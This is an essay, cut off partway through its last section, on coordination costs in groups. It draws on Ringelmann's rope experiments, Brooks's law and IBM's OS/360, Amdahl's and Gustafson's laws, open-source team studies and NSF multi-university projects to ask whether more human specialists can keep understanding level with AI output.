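# Coordination costs and whether more specialists can keep human understanding level with AI output

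## What coordination costs are and why copying changes the question

A group can do a job that is too large for one person by dividing it among its members. Coordination cost is the time and effort they spend dividing the work, keeping each other informed and combining their results, rather than doing the work itself. For a co-written book, this includes meetings about who writes which chapter, but not the writing. Organisational researchers make a similar distinction. The US National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review of research on scientific teams, separates "taskwork", such as collecting data, from "teamwork", such as explaining a complex idea clearly to a colleague.

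Integration is the part of coordination that joins separately made pieces into a consistent whole. Becker and Murphy (1994) illustrate it with historians in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. If each historian studied only a few years of the past, each would know those years better than anyone does now. But events extend beyond any short period, so each would also have to reconcile their account with those of historians studying neighbouring periods. Dividing the past into larger, more self-contained periods would save much of that effort, but each historian would be somewhat less expert.

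A specialist here is a person who knows one part of a subject well enough to judge new work in it, which takes more knowledge than reading the work. A group of specialists has shared understanding of a result when its members can together explain and check all of it, even if no single member knows all of it.

A group's output is whatever it delivers, such as a program, a bridge or a proof, and it can exist without shared understanding. For example, a company may sell working software that nobody on its staff can explain now that the original programmers have all left. If AI systems produce most of the output, people may lack that understanding from the first day, because none of them had to understand the work to make it.

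### Why people divide knowledge

Specialisation has grown along with knowledge. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, against more than 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth. The economist Benjamin Jones gave the standard explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Because nobody is born knowing anything, he argues, anyone who wants to add to a field must first learn a good part of what earlier generations found. As that stock of knowledge grows, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or learn a narrower part of it, which makes them more dependent on a team because they can do less alone.

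Jones checked this against records of inventors and found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) adds that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives, which lowers their total output if nothing else changes. Specialists therefore take longer to train than before and then work at the frontier for less time.

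Publication records show that research teams have grown. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) counted authors on 19.9 million papers and inventors on 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, which doesn't require large laboratories, the share of team papers rose from 19% to 57%. The humanities were the exception, and single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers there. The rise has continued since then. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, describe a steady increase across fields and see collaboration as a way to combine knowledge that one person could hardly master.

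None of this proves that the burden of knowledge is the cause. Wuchty and his co-authors list other possible causes, including cheaper communication, changing habits about who is named as an author, and growth in the number of researchers. The case of mathematics, though, counts against expensive equipment as the full explanation.

Team papers also received more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. But two-author papers in the 1990s received only 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author. Citations are a crude measure, and people who share the work may also finish more papers, so this is only weak evidence of coordination costs.

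The essay *against the burden of knowledge* objects that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. For example, astronomers who improved on Copernicus by replacing circular orbits with ellipses did not need to learn Ptolemy's elaborate earlier system. This does happen, and it makes a field easier to enter. But training and team size, averaged over all fields, rose through a century that included relativity. Such replacement seems to have been too rare, or too local, to undo the accumulation of knowledge.

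### What a group loses

The oldest measurements of what people lose by working together come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who recorded in the 1880s how much force workers could exert when pushing or pulling a load. Psychologists knew his results only from a short German summary of 1927 until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the figures from that summary. One person pulling on a rope averaged 63 kg. At that rate three people would pull 189 kg and eight would pull 504 kg, but three pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg, less than half the expected amount.

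The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for such a gap between what a group could achieve if its members' efforts combined perfectly and what it does achieve. Steiner noticed that in Ringelmann's data the loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Three people form three pairs and lost 29 kg, while eight people form 28 pairs and lost 256 kg, so the loss was between 9 and 10 kg per pair. The rule can't hold for much larger groups, because at 9 kg per pair, fifteen people would pull nothing.

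It also combines two losses. People may pull at slightly different moments or in different directions (lost coordination), or they may pull less hard because others are there (lost motivation). Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) separated the two in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They first repeated the rope test with student volunteers. Pairs reached 91% of their combined solo strength, threes 82% and sixes 78%, so the loss nearly levelled off after the third person. They then blindfolded one student at the front of the rope and placed confederates behind, who grunted and swayed the rope without pulling, so that nobody's timing could interfere with the student's. Students still pulled at only about 85% of their solo strength when they believed two others were helping, and stayed at that level when the supposed group grew to six. Most of the loss in the real groups therefore came from lost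 motivation.

Poor coordination and reduced effort contributed more equally to the loss when people shouted. Latane and colleagues put blindfolds and headphones on groups of six students and asked them to shout as loudly as they could. The groups produced 36% of the sum of their members' solo shouts. Students who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting too reached 74% of their solo level. Latane and colleagues concluded that about half the loss came from poor coordination and half from reduced effort.

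The two losses call for different remedies. Latane and colleagues expected people to work equally hard in groups of any size if others could see and reward each person's contribution. Coordination losses would remain even if everyone tried their hardest. Becker and Murphy's term "coordination cost" also covers shirking. The size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to research or programming. Everyone pulling on a rope does the same thing, so these experiments measure the losses from working together without any of the gains from specialising.

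### Counting the links

Most arguments about group size begin with Steiner's count of pairs. If everyone in a group of n people must talk to everyone else, the group needs n(n-1)/2 links. In a hierarchy, where everyone except the person at the top reports to one other person, it needs only n-1.

| People | Pairwise links | Links in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

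If each link takes half an hour a week, a member of the group of ten spends 4.5 hours a week talking to colleagues. A member of the group of a hundred spends 49.5 hours, which leaves no time for work. The same arithmetic underlies Brooks's law, the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

Real groups avoid this, most commonly with a hierarchy. If every manager has ten subordinates, 1,111 people fit into four levels, but a question from a bottom-level worker in one division to one in another crosses six links and passes through five managers. Each manager may shorten the question or get it slightly wrong. That can be good enough for delivering a product, but it is less obviously good enough for shared understanding, which needs people on both sides of the point where two parts meet who can check that the parts agree.

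The other way is modular work, in which the group divides the job into parts that connect only through agreed interfaces, so that people can do one part without knowing how another works internally. The historians with their self-contained periods do a version of this. Most of the 499,500 links among a thousand people are then unnecessary. The pairwise count is therefore a maximum, and how close a group comes to it depends on how cleanly its work divides. Scientific work can be hard to divide this way. The National Academies observe that scientific teams often need "deep knowledge integration", merging expertise from different disciplines, and that large teams often struggle with complex coordination and communication.

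### Work that cannot be split

Even if communication were perfect and took no time or effort, extra workers would help only with the part of a job that can be divided. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) made this argument about machines. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that this housekeeping had to be done in sequence. He thought programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

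Later writers turned the argument into a formula, Amdahl's law. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of a task that must be done step by step and cannot be split among workers. One worker needs one unit of time. N workers still need s for the serial part, but only (1-s)/N for the rest, so the speedup is

S(N) = 1/(s + (1-s)/N).

If s = 0.1, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times. The speedup never reaches ten, however many workers are added. The formula leaves out coordination costs, so real groups should do worse. In a small example of such a cost from Amdahl, two processors that share a memory sometimes need it at the same moment, so together they deliver about 1.8 times the performance of one.

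John Gustafson, who worked with a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that hardly anyone buys a thousand processors to solve the same problem faster. People solve a bigger problem in the same time, and the serial part usually takes about as long as before. If a tenth of the running time on the large machine is serial, a thousand processors do about 900 times the work that one processor could do in that time. Sandia's machine reached speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 on three practical applications.

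Gustafson's law and Amdahl's law apply to different kinds of AI output. Gustafson's applies to a thousand separate results that are each within one specialist's reach. More results then require more specialists, but the specialists hardly need to talk to each other. Amdahl's applies to one long result whose later steps make sense only to someone who has absorbed the earlier ones, so extra readers help only up to a point.

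### Adding a copy and adding a person

A copy is another running instance of the same trained AI model. After training the model once, the developer can run as many copies as the available computers will hold, and each starts with all of the model's skills. A new human specialist needs years of education, and according to Jones's evidence, that education has been getting longer.

Two copies of one model also share all their training from the start, whereas people have to pay for training in each other's fields. Becker and Murphy note that lawyers and economists coordinate more easily when some of them hold degrees in both subjects, and that fewer people train in both economics and medicine because a medical degree costs so much more. The copies probably share the same gaps too, which would make a second copy a weaker check on the first than a second expert with different training.

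Copies do not share working memory, the material each one is using during a task. If one copy discovers halfway through that an assumption is false, the others don't have that information until the first copy writes it down and they read it. They can duplicate each other's work or build on incompatible choices, much as people do. Copies therefore have coordination costs too. Going from 100 workers to 200 raises the number of possible links between them from 4,950 to 19,900, whether the workers are people or programs.

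The ease of copying does not settle whether more specialists can keep up. A developer with enough computers can double the number of copies in an afternoon, but the output will double only if the work divides easily into separate parts or the copies can coordinate with little effort. Doubling the number of specialists takes years, and the larger group must spend more of its time combining what its members know in order to understand the whole. The answer depends on whether coordination costs grow faster, as numbers rise, for the copies producing the work or for the people trying to understand it.

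## IBM's OS/360 and Brooks's law

Operating System/360 (OS/360) was the software that managed the memory, disks and programs of IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s. Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) describes how IBM built it. Brooks managed the development of the computers, then took charge of the operating system in 1964 and left for a university the next year. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360, including writers, clerks and machine operators. Brooks estimated that the work took about 5,000 person-years from 1963 to 1966. The system came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Its first several releases performed poorly, but it later became reliable and widely used.

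Brooks blamed himself for assigning the system's specifications, which set out what it would do for its users, to 150 programmers instead of a ten-person design group. The design manager had said that his group could write them properly in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. The programming manager had said that his staff could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle. The programmers finished three months late, taking as long as the designers had asked for, and did the job worse. Brooks estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

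Brooks had also tried to keep everyone informed. Each programmer received the project workbook, which held every specification, standard and technical memo. Within six months it was five feet thick, and about 150 changed pages arrived each day for people to file by hand. IBM switched to microfiche, which saved a million dollars and eliminated most of the filing. But people still had just as much to read, and Brooks noted that without filing the pages, they might not look at the changes at all.

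### Why more people can take longer

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced it as "oversimplifying outrageously", but twenty years later he still called it the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth", according to McConnell's *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999).

The book's title refers to the unit managers used to estimate jobs. Twelve man-months can mean three people for four months or twelve people for one, and the wages are the same. Brooks argued that the progress is the same only if workers can divide the job and never need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. He gave three reasons why programming is different.

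Newcomers have to learn the project's technology, goals and plan of work. This training is separate from the years of education that make a specialist, since Brooks was writing about people who could already program. A new copy of an AI model would lack the same project knowledge. The people who know the system have to teach the newcomers, and they stop working on it while they teach. Training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.

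If every part of a job has to fit every other part, communication grows with the number of pairs of parts, which rises faster than the number of parts. Brooks cited figures from Joel Aron, an IBM manager who had studied nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where they interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. On OS/360, the groups writing control programs, which run the machine, produced 600 to 800 instructions per person per year, while groups writing language translators produced 2,000 to 3,000. The control programs were also harder to write, so it's difficult to say how much of the gap came from coordination. In data from Bell Telephone Laboratories, groups of 60 and 83 programmers produced about a quarter as much per person as groups of 9 and 13. Brooks couldn't tell whether the control programs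 there took more people because they were complicated, or became complicated because more people worked on them.

Some of the work can't be divided. Programmers often have to fix one bug before they can see the next, and nobody can test the whole system until all its parts exist. Brooks's rule was a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. If extra programmers could speed up only the coding, they would save at most a sixth of the time. In Amdahl's terms, the serial fraction would be 5/6 and the speedup could never exceed 1.2. This is the worst case, since people can share some planning and testing.

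### When the date slips and when it doesn't

Brooks gave the example of a job planned for three people over four months, or twelve person-months. The first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. If the estimate for the rest was right, nine person-months of work remain, so the same three people will need three more months and finish a month late. The manager adds two people to catch up.

One of the original three spends a month training them. The other two do two person-months of work in that time, which leaves seven. Five trained people can do seven person-months in 1.4 months, so the team finishes 2.4 months after the newcomers arrived. That misses the deadline but is better than three months. However, the team now has to divide the job five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. If this adds three person-months, the five people finish after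 three months, and adding the newcomers has saved no time. Brooks expected roughly this outcome.

The same arithmetic works for other cases. Let D be the months the original team would still need, m the number of newcomers, T the months of training, k the number of people who give it, and X the extra work from dividing the job again and from added communication. Adding people brings the date forward only if

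m × D > (m + k) × T + X.

The left side is the work the newcomers would do by the original team's finishing date if they were productive from their first day. The right side is the work lost to training and reorganising. In Brooks's example both sides equal six person-months. With his figures for training, the results for different amounts of remaining work are:

| Months the original three still need | Months with two people added, if X = 0 | Months with two people added, if X = 3 |
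|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Adding people with a month left delays the project even if redividing the work takes no time, but adding them with six months left saves more than a month.

McConnell, a writer on software estimation, disputed the law on both training and timing. He called a month of training "absurdly conservative" for a project on which three people had worked for only two months. If a week is enough, training takes 0.75 person-months instead of 3, and the team of five finishes about two weeks sooner than the original three would have, even with X = 3. But a month seems more reasonable for a system like OS/360, which had a five-foot workbook.

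His point about timing seems to me too strong to leave as a footnote to the training dispute, because it changes which row of the table applies.

 

Managers of late projects rarely know how much work is left. McConnell describes projects that slip by three weeks and then keep slipping for six months. Their managers add nobody because three weeks is too short to train anyone, though six months would have been enough. They believe they are in the first row of the table when they are in the last. When a late project does add people and still finishes late, the newcomers may be blamed for a delay that came from the original estimate.

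### Keeping the design in a few minds

Brooks thought the most important quality of a large system was conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole system reflects one set of design ideas. He would rather leave out a good feature than include one that didn't fit. He thought such a design had to come from one person, or from very few people who agreed.

A small team would take too long to write something the size of OS/360, though. Brooks imagined ten programmers who were each seven times as productive as ordinary ones, and assumed that having so few colleagues to talk to would make them another seven times as productive. He calculated that they would still have needed ten years.

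Brooks's answer was to separate designing a system from building it. He compared a system's architecture to the face, hands and winding knob of a clock, which are all a person needs to understand to tell the time. A small group of architects decides these outward features for the whole system, and many other people work out the mechanism behind them. IBM had divided the work this way on the System/360 computers, and Brooks thought it had succeeded, but IBM had failed to do so on the operating system. The contrast suggests that the separation helps, though hardware and software differ in other ways too.

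To implement the system, Brooks adopted Harlan Mills's proposal for a "surgical team" of ten. One programmer, the surgeon, designs a piece of the system, writes the code and its documentation, and tests it. A less experienced copilot knows all the code and argues over the design, but the surgeon decides. The other eight members are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Two hundred people then form twenty teams, and only the twenty surgeons have to agree on the design. The surgeons form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 among all 200 people. Brooks could cite only one small trial of such a team, which had gone very well.

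This arrangement lowers coordination costs by limiting how many people need to understand the work. In a team of ten, two people know the code. The other eight save them time but can't explain or check the code themselves. If anyone is to understand all of the team's work, the team can produce only as much as two people can follow.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had proposed that programmers should see only the interfaces of other people's modules and never the code inside. Brooks rejected this idea in 1975, calling reliance on perfectly defined interfaces "a recipe for disaster". But Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, wrote that Parnas had been right and that he himself had been wrong to show everyone everything. By then the OS/360 workbook, which had grown to more than 10,000 pages, had become an example of what to avoid.

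### Simulations and commercial records

Researchers turned to simulation because nobody can build OS/360 twice with different staffing. *Lessons learned from modeling the dynamics of software development* (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1988) drew on a system dynamics model, which tracks quantities such as staff and unfinished work and calculates how each affects the others over time. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used such a model to simulate the staffing of a real project. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid varied how fast people left, how fast the project replaced them and how long the replacements took to become useful. These factors could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

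In the simulations in *Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999), adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it, which agrees with the table above. A simulation depends on what its builders assume about training and communication, so it can show that Brooks's reasoning is consistent and where it stops applying, but not how large the costs are in real teams.

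QSM, a vendor of software estimation tools, compared large and average-sized teams in its own database of commercial projects. Large teams did not take notably longer, and on small projects they were sometimes quicker, though that advantage disappeared by 100,000 lines of code. They produced more defects and cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times for one of a million. QSM sells advice on staffing, and its customers may have put large teams on projects that were already in trouble. The study also did not compare late projects that added people with late projects that didn't. Still, as in the simulations, the extra people show up more clearly in the cost than in the completion date.

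### Why two studies of open-source teams disagreed

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. They keep a public record of each change, called a commit, so researchers can measure far more teams than Brooks could. Two groups with members at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. It divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. On average, commits grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so when the number of developers doubled, total commits rose by a factor of about 2.5 and commits per developer rose by about 26%.

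Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. One commit can prompt another, as when someone fixes a bug in newly added code. Contributions are also extremely unequal, so a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. If inequality is the main reason, output per person rises even though no one benefits from having more colleagues.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects with more than 50 developers each. They measured output by the number of characters changed in each commit, and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. According to Maillart and Sornette's summary of the results in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), weekly output per team member scaled as team size to the power −0.86, so doubling a team cut output per member by 45% and raised total output by only 10%.

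Much of that fall comes from members who did nothing in a given week. Among developers who were active that week, output per person fell by only 22% when the team doubled. A project loses output when volunteers drift away, but that loss isn't necessarily a coordination cost. Scholtes and his co-authors did find some evidence of coordination costs, since output per person fell most steeply in projects where growth forced developers to build on more of each other's changes. But team size explained only about 25% of the variation in output per team member and about 8% per active developer.

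Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. In the 2014 sample, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 contributors, and the gains faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at a time. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying each group's method to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

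| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method affected the results much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each group's method. Sornette's group had averaged only the periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically significant, which excluded many periods with hardly any link. Scholtes's group had included the first months of each project, when a few developers often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. Correcting both biases narrowed the gap, but output still grew faster than the team in 85% of all projects by one method and 37% by the other.

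The different time windows may explain some of what remains, though Gut and Goldman did not test this fully. In a busy week before a release, more people submit changes and each of them submits more. Output per person in a five-day count would then rise with the number of contributors, even if working together had made nobody more productive.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote (2022) later assembled a much larger set of projects to explain the disagreement. According to Gut and Goldman's summary, the results suggest that teams of fewer than 20 became slightly more productive as they grew, while larger teams became less productive. Productivity was also lower where developers more often edited code that someone else had written, which would require them to understand that person's work.

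Gut and Goldman also describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The study used an "effective team size", which equals the number of members if all do the same amount of work and is smaller if a few do most of it. For example, a team of ten has an effective size of about 1.7 if one person does 90% of the work and the others share the rest equally. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive. Such teams resemble Brooks's surgical team, though good programmers may simply end up doing most of the work wherever they are.

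None of these projects had a deadline, and no researcher assigned people to them at random. They are evidence about how output changes with team size, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a manager adds people to a late project.

### Does better management remove the cost?

Writing for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues that Brooks's law only describes bad management. He accepts that communication problems grow with a team, but says that competent managers know how to set up ways of dealing with them. He calls this ability almost the definition of a good manager. Under that definition, no evidence could count against his claim, because a manager whose project slips after adding people was by definition not a good one.

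Meyer claims in *A theorem of software engineering* that a well-managed project can use more people to finish sooner than its most economical schedule, but by no more than 25%. He bases this testable claim on studies and cost models that McConnell had collected. Under this limit, a twelve-month project could take nine months but not eight. If people and months traded evenly, a team a third larger would finish in nine months at the same total cost, but in the studies Meyer relies on, the cost goes up. The 25% limit applies to shortening an estimated schedule with extra staff, so it doesn't refute Brooks's law, which covers only people added to a project that is already late.

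Some reorganisation does remove work rather than shift it to someone else. Under Parnas's scheme, programmers no longer read thousands of pages about parts of the system they will never touch. But somebody has to define the interfaces, and mistakes in them show up when the parts are joined. In OS/360, for example, managers limited how much memory each group's part could use but not how often it could fetch data from disk. Groups that ran out of memory moved material to disk or into space that belonged to another group's part. Each reported meeting its target. A simulation of the whole system then showed one compiler processing only five statements a minute.

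Written records don't fully replace the people who understand a system. By 1995 Brooks had watched about half a dozen attempts to move a software project from one laboratory to another, and none had succeeded. The new teams had good documentation, some well-advanced designs and even some of the original staff, but they started over anyway. Brooks attributed the failures to breaking up teams whose members had learned to work together. Half a dozen anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of a team's shared understanding is never written down.

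Meyer is right that organisation matters, but it removes only part of the coordination work. People no longer have to learn what they don't need for their own part, and the work of making the parts fit together passes to a few architects, surgeons and testers. This is usually worthwhile when the aim is a finished product. If people also need to understand the product, those few have to absorb what everyone else makes, and each additional programmer gives them more to absorb.

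## American research projects spread over several universities

Unlike IBM's programmers, who worked for one company, researchers at different universities have no common manager to decide who does what. Yet a group that needs more specialists in a narrow subject often has to find them elsewhere, because one university seldom employs many. Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the coordination costs of such collaboration. They studied 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), then 491 more, and later, with two colleagues, followed 549 research groups.

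The 62 projects came from Knowledge and Distributed Intelligence (KDI), a two-year programme that NSF started in 1998 to support research across disciplines, especially between computer science and other sciences. One project set out to model the earth in three dimensions to better predict oil reserves. NSF invited researchers from all 71 KDI projects to a workshop. According to NSF's *Taking Stock of the KDI*, the successes the researchers described fell into four categories: new ideas, new tools, student training and outreach. Cummings, a former postdoctoral researcher in the programme, then surveyed the grant holders.

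Cummings and Kiesler first reported their results in a 2003 conference paper, *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*. They counted separately how many disciplines and how many universities each project's principal investigators (the senior researchers responsible for a grant) came from. Projects with more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. The 2005 journal article, whose abstract is in NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, reached the same conclusions.

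*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007) found the same disadvantage for projects with more universities among 491 projects. These were Information Technology Research projects from 2001 to 2003, according to *Collaboration on the Web*, a 2009 lecture by Scott Klemmer at Stanford. In Klemmer's summary of the two studies, the number of universities was most clearly linked to new knowledge and training, more weakly to new tools, and not notably to outreach.

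### Why universities mattered more than disciplines

People from different disciplines may misunderstand each other, but if they work in the same building they have many chances to notice. Klemmer remarks that people in one place get common ground and quick exchanges without extra effort. INSciTS's *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, a set of slides from a network for research on scientific teams, lists the problems of working at a distance, including the loss of informal conversation and of awareness of what colleagues are doing, as well as delays, misunderstandings and local distractions. People from different disciplines have more to explain to each other, and they lose the easiest chances to do it when they work at different universities.

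Universities also have their own rules. In a 2011 essay, Cummings and Kiesler describe a researcher who needed equipment that belonged to the same project at another university, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented moving it. One university may teach in semesters and its partner in quarters, so the investigators are busy at different times. One may require an office to evaluate any intellectual property, while the other doesn't. Even perfect video calls wouldn't solve these problems. Counting the universities in a project can't, alone, separate the effects of these problems from the effects of distance.

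The finding that extra disciplines did no harm may not apply widely. KDI paid for cross-disciplinary research, so its applicants presumably wanted to work with other disciplines, and NSF picked the proposals it thought most promising. A sample of 62 projects could also be too small to detect a modest harm.

Later evidence from groups at several research centres is mixed. In *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, groups that published in journals from a wider range of disciplines produced more papers. Their median citations rose with the range of disciplines up to a point and then fell. The link between range and number of papers is hard to interpret, because a group that publishes more has more chances to appear in different fields' journals.

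### Coordination that didn't happen

Cummings and Kiesler also asked what the investigators had done to coordinate their work. Among the 491 projects, dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were especially good predictors of success. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate.

Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis to test whether insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities had fewer outcomes. This method estimates how outcomes vary with the number of universities, then repeats the estimate while holding the amount of coordination constant. If the disadvantage shrinks or disappears in the second estimate, a lack of coordination can account for it. They concluded that insufficient coordination did explain the link.

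Brooks's programmers at IBM had to spend time on the daily changes to their workbook, whereas the university investigators seem to have responded to the burden of coordination by doing less of it. The resulting loss shows up only in the projects' results, so a count of the hours spent in meetings might make their coordination costs look low.

Dividing responsibility can help because people then depend less on each other. Cummings and Kiesler give the example of the Human Genome Project, in which thousands of scientists worked from 1990 to 2003 to sequence human DNA. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre in Britain for much of that time, recalled that "at first everyone did everything". He came to think it was more efficient and accurate to recruit people with different skills, from sequencing technology to computer analysis, and divide the work among them by skill.

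The evidence for meeting in person is weaker. KDI projects that brought people together, for example at a project workshop, lost less from having many universities, but the improvement was slight, according to the 2005 article. Walsh and Maloney questioned members of other scientific teams for *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (2007). Coordination problems were more common in teams that were larger or more dispersed, or whose members depended more on each other's work. Teams that used email more reported fewer problems, but phone calls and face-to-face meetings made no significant difference. However, teams with more problems may hold more meetings, which would hide any benefit.

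Having worked together before seems to help. In another study listed by NESCent, Cummings and Kiesler (2008) compared 3,911 pairs of collaborators. Pairs who had already shared a project had stronger working ties, and distance and differences between disciplines harmed them less. A group that grows quickly has few such pairs. If ten people who have all worked together add ten who are new to them and to each other, only 45 of the 190 pairs in the new group have worked together before.

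Copies of an AI model would not have to travel or work around mismatched teaching terms, but they would still have to divide responsibility and pass on knowledge.

### When size and variety rise together

In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), Cummings, Kiesler and their colleagues measured the publications and citations of 549 research groups instead of asking investigators how well their projects had gone. They took these measurements before the projects started and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but each additional member added less in groups with more disciplines or more universities.

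Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that, among groups with several disciplines, researchers in groups of 13 published 42% less per person, on average, than those in groups of five. If each person in a group of five produces one unit of work, the group produces five units, while 13 people producing 0.58 units each produce about 7.5. The larger group has eight more people but produces only about 2.5 more units, or about 0.3 per additional person. These are averages across different groups, so adding eight people to a particular group of five might have had a larger or smaller effect.

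Disciplines therefore mattered in the 2013 study, though they had seemed harmless in the first. This may be because variety does little damage until a group is large. Five people form ten pairs and can probably talk through their differences, but 13 people form 78 pairs. The two studies also measured different things. An investigator may be right that a project produced new ideas and trained students well even if it led to few papers.

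Some of the loss may come from lower motivation, as it did in the rope-pulling experiments. Cummings, Kiesler and their colleagues had expected people in mixed groups to identify less with the group. They expected this to matter more in large groups, whose members need more encouragement and coordination. In interviews, members of large, mixed groups complained of communication problems, but they also said they didn't know their colleagues well and lacked personal chemistry with them.

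Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, imagines an official with $1.5 million left, who can fund either one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. If the work divides into nearly independent parts, Cummings expects the team of 15 to publish more. If it requires people to combine several disciplines, universities or interdependent tasks, he expects more from the three small teams, because each has much less to integrate. He bases this prediction on the research he reviews, and nobody has tested it by assigning money at random.

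Counting papers also favours the small teams because it leaves out the work of reconciling their results. Three separate teams can publish without doing that work, but someone has to do it afterwards if people need to explain and check all three sets of results as one body of knowledge.

### Other explanations for the results

Investigators in the first two studies reported on both their coordination and their outcomes. People who are pleased with a project may remember it as well organised, which would link reported coordination to reported outcomes even if coordination had no effect. The surveys also came early, and according to NSF's account of KDI, the consequences of innovative research may not be known for years.

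Nobody assigned projects to one university or several at random. Researchers may look for partners elsewhere when a problem is unusually hard, and hard problems produce fewer successes wherever people work on them. NSF's selection of projects could have had a similar effect. Cummings notes that, among proposals reviewers had rated similarly before the panels met, the ones that won funding had more people and more universities. He suggests that this preference gives large teams an early advantage. But if panels accepted weaker proposals because they involved several universities, those projects would have done less well even with perfect coordination.

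Cummings grades the 2005 and 2007 studies as weak evidence of cause and effect and the 2013 study as moderate. He found no published study of scientific teams that offered strong evidence. The 2013 study has the higher grade because it followed groups over time and accounted for their earlier record. It is the best of the three for estimating what people lose as a group grows, though not for showing why they lose it.

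His review also found that members of larger teams reported worse coordination in studies of dozens or hundreds of teams, while larger teams produced more papers, patents and citations in studies of thousands or millions. No study he reviewed found that larger teams produced less overall. Both findings can be true, since a larger team may waste a good deal of effort and still produce more than a smaller one. The larger studies didn't measure how the teams worked, so they can't show how much effort was wasted.

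Studies based on publication databases also have a selection problem that the NSF studies partly avoid. The databases contain only teams that published something, while a sample of funded projects can include teams that never did. Author lists can also misstate team size. Cummings describes an imaginary team that starts with five members and ends with five authors, although nine people worked on it along the way. Readers may also assume that a paper with more authors is better, in which case some of the extra citations would reflect the length of the author list.

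### Distance and newer technology

The KDI investigators worked before video calls were common, so their difficulties might be out of date. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) covers 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The average distance between co-authors of papers grew from about 100 km to nearly 1,000 km over the period. Lin and colleagues compared teams in one city with remote teams, whose members were in two or more cities. They called a work disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing its references.

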